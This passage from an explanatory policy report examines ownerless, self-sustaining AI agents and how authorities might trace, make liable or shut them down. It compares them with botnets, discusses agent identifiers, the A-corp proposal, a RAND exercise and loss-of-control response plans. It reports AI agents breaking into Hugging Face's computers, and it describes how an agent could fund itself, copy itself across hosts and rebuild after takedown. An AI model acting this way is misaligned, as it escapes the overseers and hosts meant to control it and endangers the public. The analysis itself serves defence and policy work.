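| All income stops while the agent is running ten copies | $300 | 2 |
| All income stops while the agent is renting its own eight-chip server at an assumed $20 an hour | $486 | About 1 |
| Issuers freeze all the savings but income continues | None | It keeps running |

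The last row is the least obvious. A freeze locks up only the money in the wallet at the time, and an agent that earns more than it spends can keep running without savings as long as customers can still pay it. To stop it, authorities have to reach the marketplace or exchange that its income passes through.

Copies protect an agent against losing one host, but each copy has to earn enough to cover its own running costs. In the example, ten copies use up the same savings ten times as fast.

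These figures hold only if the agent spends at a constant rate. The OpenLife agents saved money and waited when their budgets shrank. If the agent in the example used its model for only one hour in ten, its costs would fall to $8.40 a day and its savings would last 71 days, though it would presumably do less harm in that time.

### How far the comparison with earlier software holds

A self-sustaining agent that rents its computing is in one respect more fragile than the ownerless software that came before it, because it stops when it can't pay. Conficker survived for years after its author abandoned it because the owners of infected computers paid for the electricity. The Tornado Cash pools also need no income, since users pay the fee for each transaction.

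An AI agent's hosts are also better placed to stop it than a botnet's victims, many of whom never learn that their machines are infected. A cloud company knows it has a customer and can end the contract, so nobody has to send commands to strangers' machines, as police had to with Emotet.

But the host may not know that the customer is an agent, or that the agent has no operator. An ownerless agent that designs posters would look much like a small business. The host would probably find out only after a complaint, and by then the agent might have copies elsewhere.

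This advantage disappears if the agent breaks into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, instead of renting its own. The computers then belong to victims rather than hosting providers, and enforcement faces the same problems of consent and borders as it does with a botnet.

An agent that adapts might also repair the kind of flaw that let defenders isolate Sality. People took months to rebuild Emotet and StealC after each was disrupted. An agent that can rewrite its own code might rebuild faster, and without anyone who could be arrested partway through.

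No agent has shown that it can do this for long while also supporting itself. The OpenLife agents changed their strategy when websites blocked them, and still earned only $5.

The lack of an operator to arrest matters most after a successful takedown. The Kelihos botnet came back repeatedly until police caught its operator, Levashov. If an agent has no operator, removing every copy might stop it permanently, because nobody is left to restart it. But if one copy survives, or someone else has the code, the agent could return, and police would have no operator to arrest. Prosecutors could still look for whoever launched it.

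Qu and colleagues expect early developers to share a wallet with their agents or collect part of the earnings, because most will want to make money. Payments to a developer would give investigators someone to look for and suggest that the agent had an owner.

### Identifiers and customer checks

Several proposals are meant to make agents traceable before they cause trouble. One is to give each agent an identifier, like a car's number plate, that websites and other agents can check. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2024.

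Businesses already have a reason to want a way of checking whom an agent works for. Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that can pay in cryptocurrency, according to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026). A small company in Boston hopes such a check will change their minds.

An ownerless agent would carry no identifier or a false one, so identifiers would help only if enough businesses refused to deal with agents that lacked a valid one. Businesses would also need a way to tell agents from people, so people might have to prove that they are human, or who they are, to use ordinary websites.

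Customer checks by cloud companies would target access to computing, which is harder for an agent to do without. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for American cloud companies when they open accounts for foreign customers. Qu and colleagues suggest that providers could also watch for unusual patterns in how automated customers acquire computing.

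Requiring hosts to verify customers' names would stop an agent from opening an account by itself and give the authorities a person to contact if an agent got out of control. But a person could open the account and then walk away, as partly happened in Running Unattended. Checks would add costs for small hosts and remove the anonymity of some customers who have good reasons for it, such as journalists working under hostile governments. A rule limited to American companies and their foreign customers would not cover domestic customers or foreign hosts.

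Qu and colleagues think central controls could make self-sustaining agents less common, but doubt they could prevent them altogether, because an agent could spread across providers and countries. That may be right, but making such agents rare would still be valuable. Sanctions on Tornado Cash had this kind of partial effect, greatly reducing its use without stopping the pools. But Qu and colleagues argue that even a few agents could do disproportionate damage, as early botnets did. Customer checks are therefore more useful against many mildly harmful agents than against a single very dangerous one.

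### Making someone liable

Courts currently treat AI as software and look for a responsible person or company. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the developers of a chatbot.

Liability is harder to apply when someone launches an agent and then abandons it. As with mixers, judging people mainly by what they did after launch would reward them for abandoning what they launched.

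The alternative is to hold people liable for launching an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes the actions of stray copies to the organisation that first deployed them, even when nobody there knows the copies exist. Qu and colleagues would hold people responsible if they materially helped to deploy an agent or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. They would also let courts freeze or seize the agent's own funds.

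These rules would give companies a strong reason to keep track of their agents, but would do less to deter people who release an agent anonymously, as an experiment or out of malice. Once an agent has changed its own methods many times, it may also be hard to prove that its original design caused a particular harm.

### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company for AI agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Unlike many American companies, it would have to disclose its owners.

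Suppose Leila owns an A-corp that sells posters. An AI manager holds the company's main digital key, which works like a signature that nobody else can forge. The manager gives a second AI permission to spend up to $100 on printing, and the printing firm checks this permission before accepting an order. If the second AI orders 500 copies of somebody else's artwork, the artist can use the record of permissions to trace the order to the A-corp, and the register of owners to trace the A-corp to Leila, without knowing which AI placed the order or whether it still exists.

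Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identity. They think the law will also need "thick" identity, a way to tell one AI agent from another, because owners cannot supervise everything their agents do. A penalty deters an agent only if it falls on the agent responsible, which is hard to identify when agents can copy themselves, split and merge.

Under the A-corp proposal, incentives would solve this problem indirectly. An AI that controls an A-corp's money has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others would spend the money on something else. Over time, each A-corp should come to act like a single agent that avoids fines because it needs its money. Nobody has tested this prediction on real A-corps.

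If Leila's A-corp had $5,000 and caused $80,000 of damage, she would normally lose only the $5,000. A court could make her pay more if she had deliberately underfunded the company, mixed its money with her own or told it to break the law. Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register their agents, but they say courts should be quick to disregard it when owners abuse it.

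Qu and colleagues worry that people could use legal personhood to avoid liability for harm their agents do. Disclosing owners would only partly address this, because the known owner of a company with almost no assets may still owe very little. It would also help to require agents with legal status to carry insurance or post a bond, as Qu and colleagues suggest.

The proposal has the same weakness as the legal wrappers for DAOs: a person who wants an untraceable agent will not register it. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration will not be enough and discuss making it compulsory. That would work mainly by having banks, hosts and other businesses refuse to serve unregistered agents. An A-corp would still be useful if a registered owner later disappeared, because a court could seize the company's assets.

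### Working out who is behind an attack

Governments may not know at first whether they are dealing with an ownerless agent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might respond. Over two months from spring 2025, four groups played senior US officials who did not know who was responsible for a fictional cyberattack. The attack had struck autonomous vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

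The groups' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, participants saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese military action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks, and it would be very hard to do both.

In the second half, set a week later, the organisers told participants that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. Many participants thought it might by then be almost impossible to respond effectively. They wanted a quick way to identify an agent's origin or owner, and precise ways to shut down particular systems.

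They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The exercise shows what people in these roles would want to know, but not how such an attack would unfold. Analysts, rather than current or former officials, filled about two-thirds of the places, and the organisers told participants who was responsible. A real government might wait longer to find out, since even OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

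### Plans for regaining control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a two-step plan for catastrophic cases in which regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly. Containment cuts the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone restores those services.

Gruetzemacher recommends different measures depending on whether the AI is working against human control. If it is not, for example when many agents interact too fast for people to follow, automatic "circuit breakers" should stop them, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. If the AI is working against human control, officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

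| Class | If the AI is resisting control | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic off switches; points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Cutting networks and access to computing, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdown orders; separating parts of national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

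Most agents that people can build today would need only class 0 measures, such as OpenAI's system for halting its own jobs or a cloud company closing one customer's account. Class 2 is for threats to humanity as a whole, because shutting down power and production could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Conficker is a reason to plan for both containment and removal. Volunteers contained it without removing it, so they had to keep withholding domain names from sale. Keeping networks or data centres shut down for that long would be far more expensive.

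Class 1 also assumes the authorities can reach the infrastructure the AI is using. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a capable AI might have spread to machines outside their control. A false alarm from an automatic circuit breaker could itself cause harm. He thinks a breaker should disconnect systems if it fails, but that would be a dangerous default for a hospital that relied on one of those systems.

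An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), put more emphasis on preparing organisations to coordinate. The two approaches complement each other, since a class 1 response would need many companies and governments to act within hours.

### Three last resorts

Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three options the United States could try alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread around the world. It finds serious problems with all three.

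**Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear weapons detonated high above the ground can damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the effect on computers is uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The pulses could also cripple the power grids people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might take the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

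The United States might try to shut down the internet by disabling the companies that carry traffic between networks, but many of these are abroad. It has more influence over the domain name system, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers have their headquarters there. But cached records would keep names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as undersea cables, satellites and private links. All of these measures would severely disrupt essential services without deleting the AI.

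Another AI could try to stop a rogue one by flooding computers with programs that use up the resources the rogue AI needs, or by finding and deleting its copies. Both methods are speculative, and either could get out of control. Both would also involve running software on strangers' machines worldwide, which raises the same legal problems as the removal of Emotet.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably, that countries need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis is the most important task. Vermeer deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but thinks they would probably be better where the authorities can identify specific targets. A host's customer records are one of the few places the authorities could look for those targets.
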